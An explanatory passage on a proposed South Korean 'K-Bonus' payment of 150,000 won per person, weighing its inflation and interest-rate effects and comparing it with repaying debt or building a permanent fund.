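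The inflation risk depends on the size of the bonus. If a bonus of 7.8 trillion won had the same effect per won as the Bank of Korea estimated in October for payments to pensioners, families and poor households, it would raise consumption growth by 0.1 percentage points or less, too little to cause much inflation. The effect would probably be smaller still, because a K-Bonus would also go to rich people, who save a larger share of what they receive.

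It is also too little to revive domestic demand, which was half of Kim Min-seok's case. A bonus of one million won each could raise consumption growth by about half a percentage point, but it would also give the central bank more reason to raise interest rates again. Higher rates would hurt people with variable-rate loans, including many of the small business owners the bonus was supposed to help. At least while the central bank thinks inflation is too high, the government can't pay a bonus large enough to lift the economy without also affecting prices.

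### Spending a temporary surplus

Another objection to the K-Bonus is that the revenue is temporary. Critics quoted by ETNews wanted the government to use it for future industries and to keep public finances sound. Park Choong-kwon called the bonus "a bill sent to future generations".

Giving each person 150,000 won would cost 7.8 trillion won, which is fairly small. If the government used that money to repay debt at 3.5 percent interest instead, it would save about 270 billion won a year, or roughly 5,000 won per person. If it put the money into a permanent fund that paid out 3 percent a year, each person would get 4,500 won a year, and those payments would take 33 years to add up to 150,000 won. Someone struggling to pay the rent would reasonably prefer the cash now, while someone with savings might prefer lower public debt.

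Temporary revenue is better suited to a single bonus than to the childcare support and veterans' allowances that the Assembly has just approved. The risk is that people come to expect the bonus every year. If the government paid 150,000 won per person annually from 2027, it would have spent about 31 trillion won by the end of 2030, nearly a quarter of the reserve. The budget office expects no additional revenue in two of those four years.
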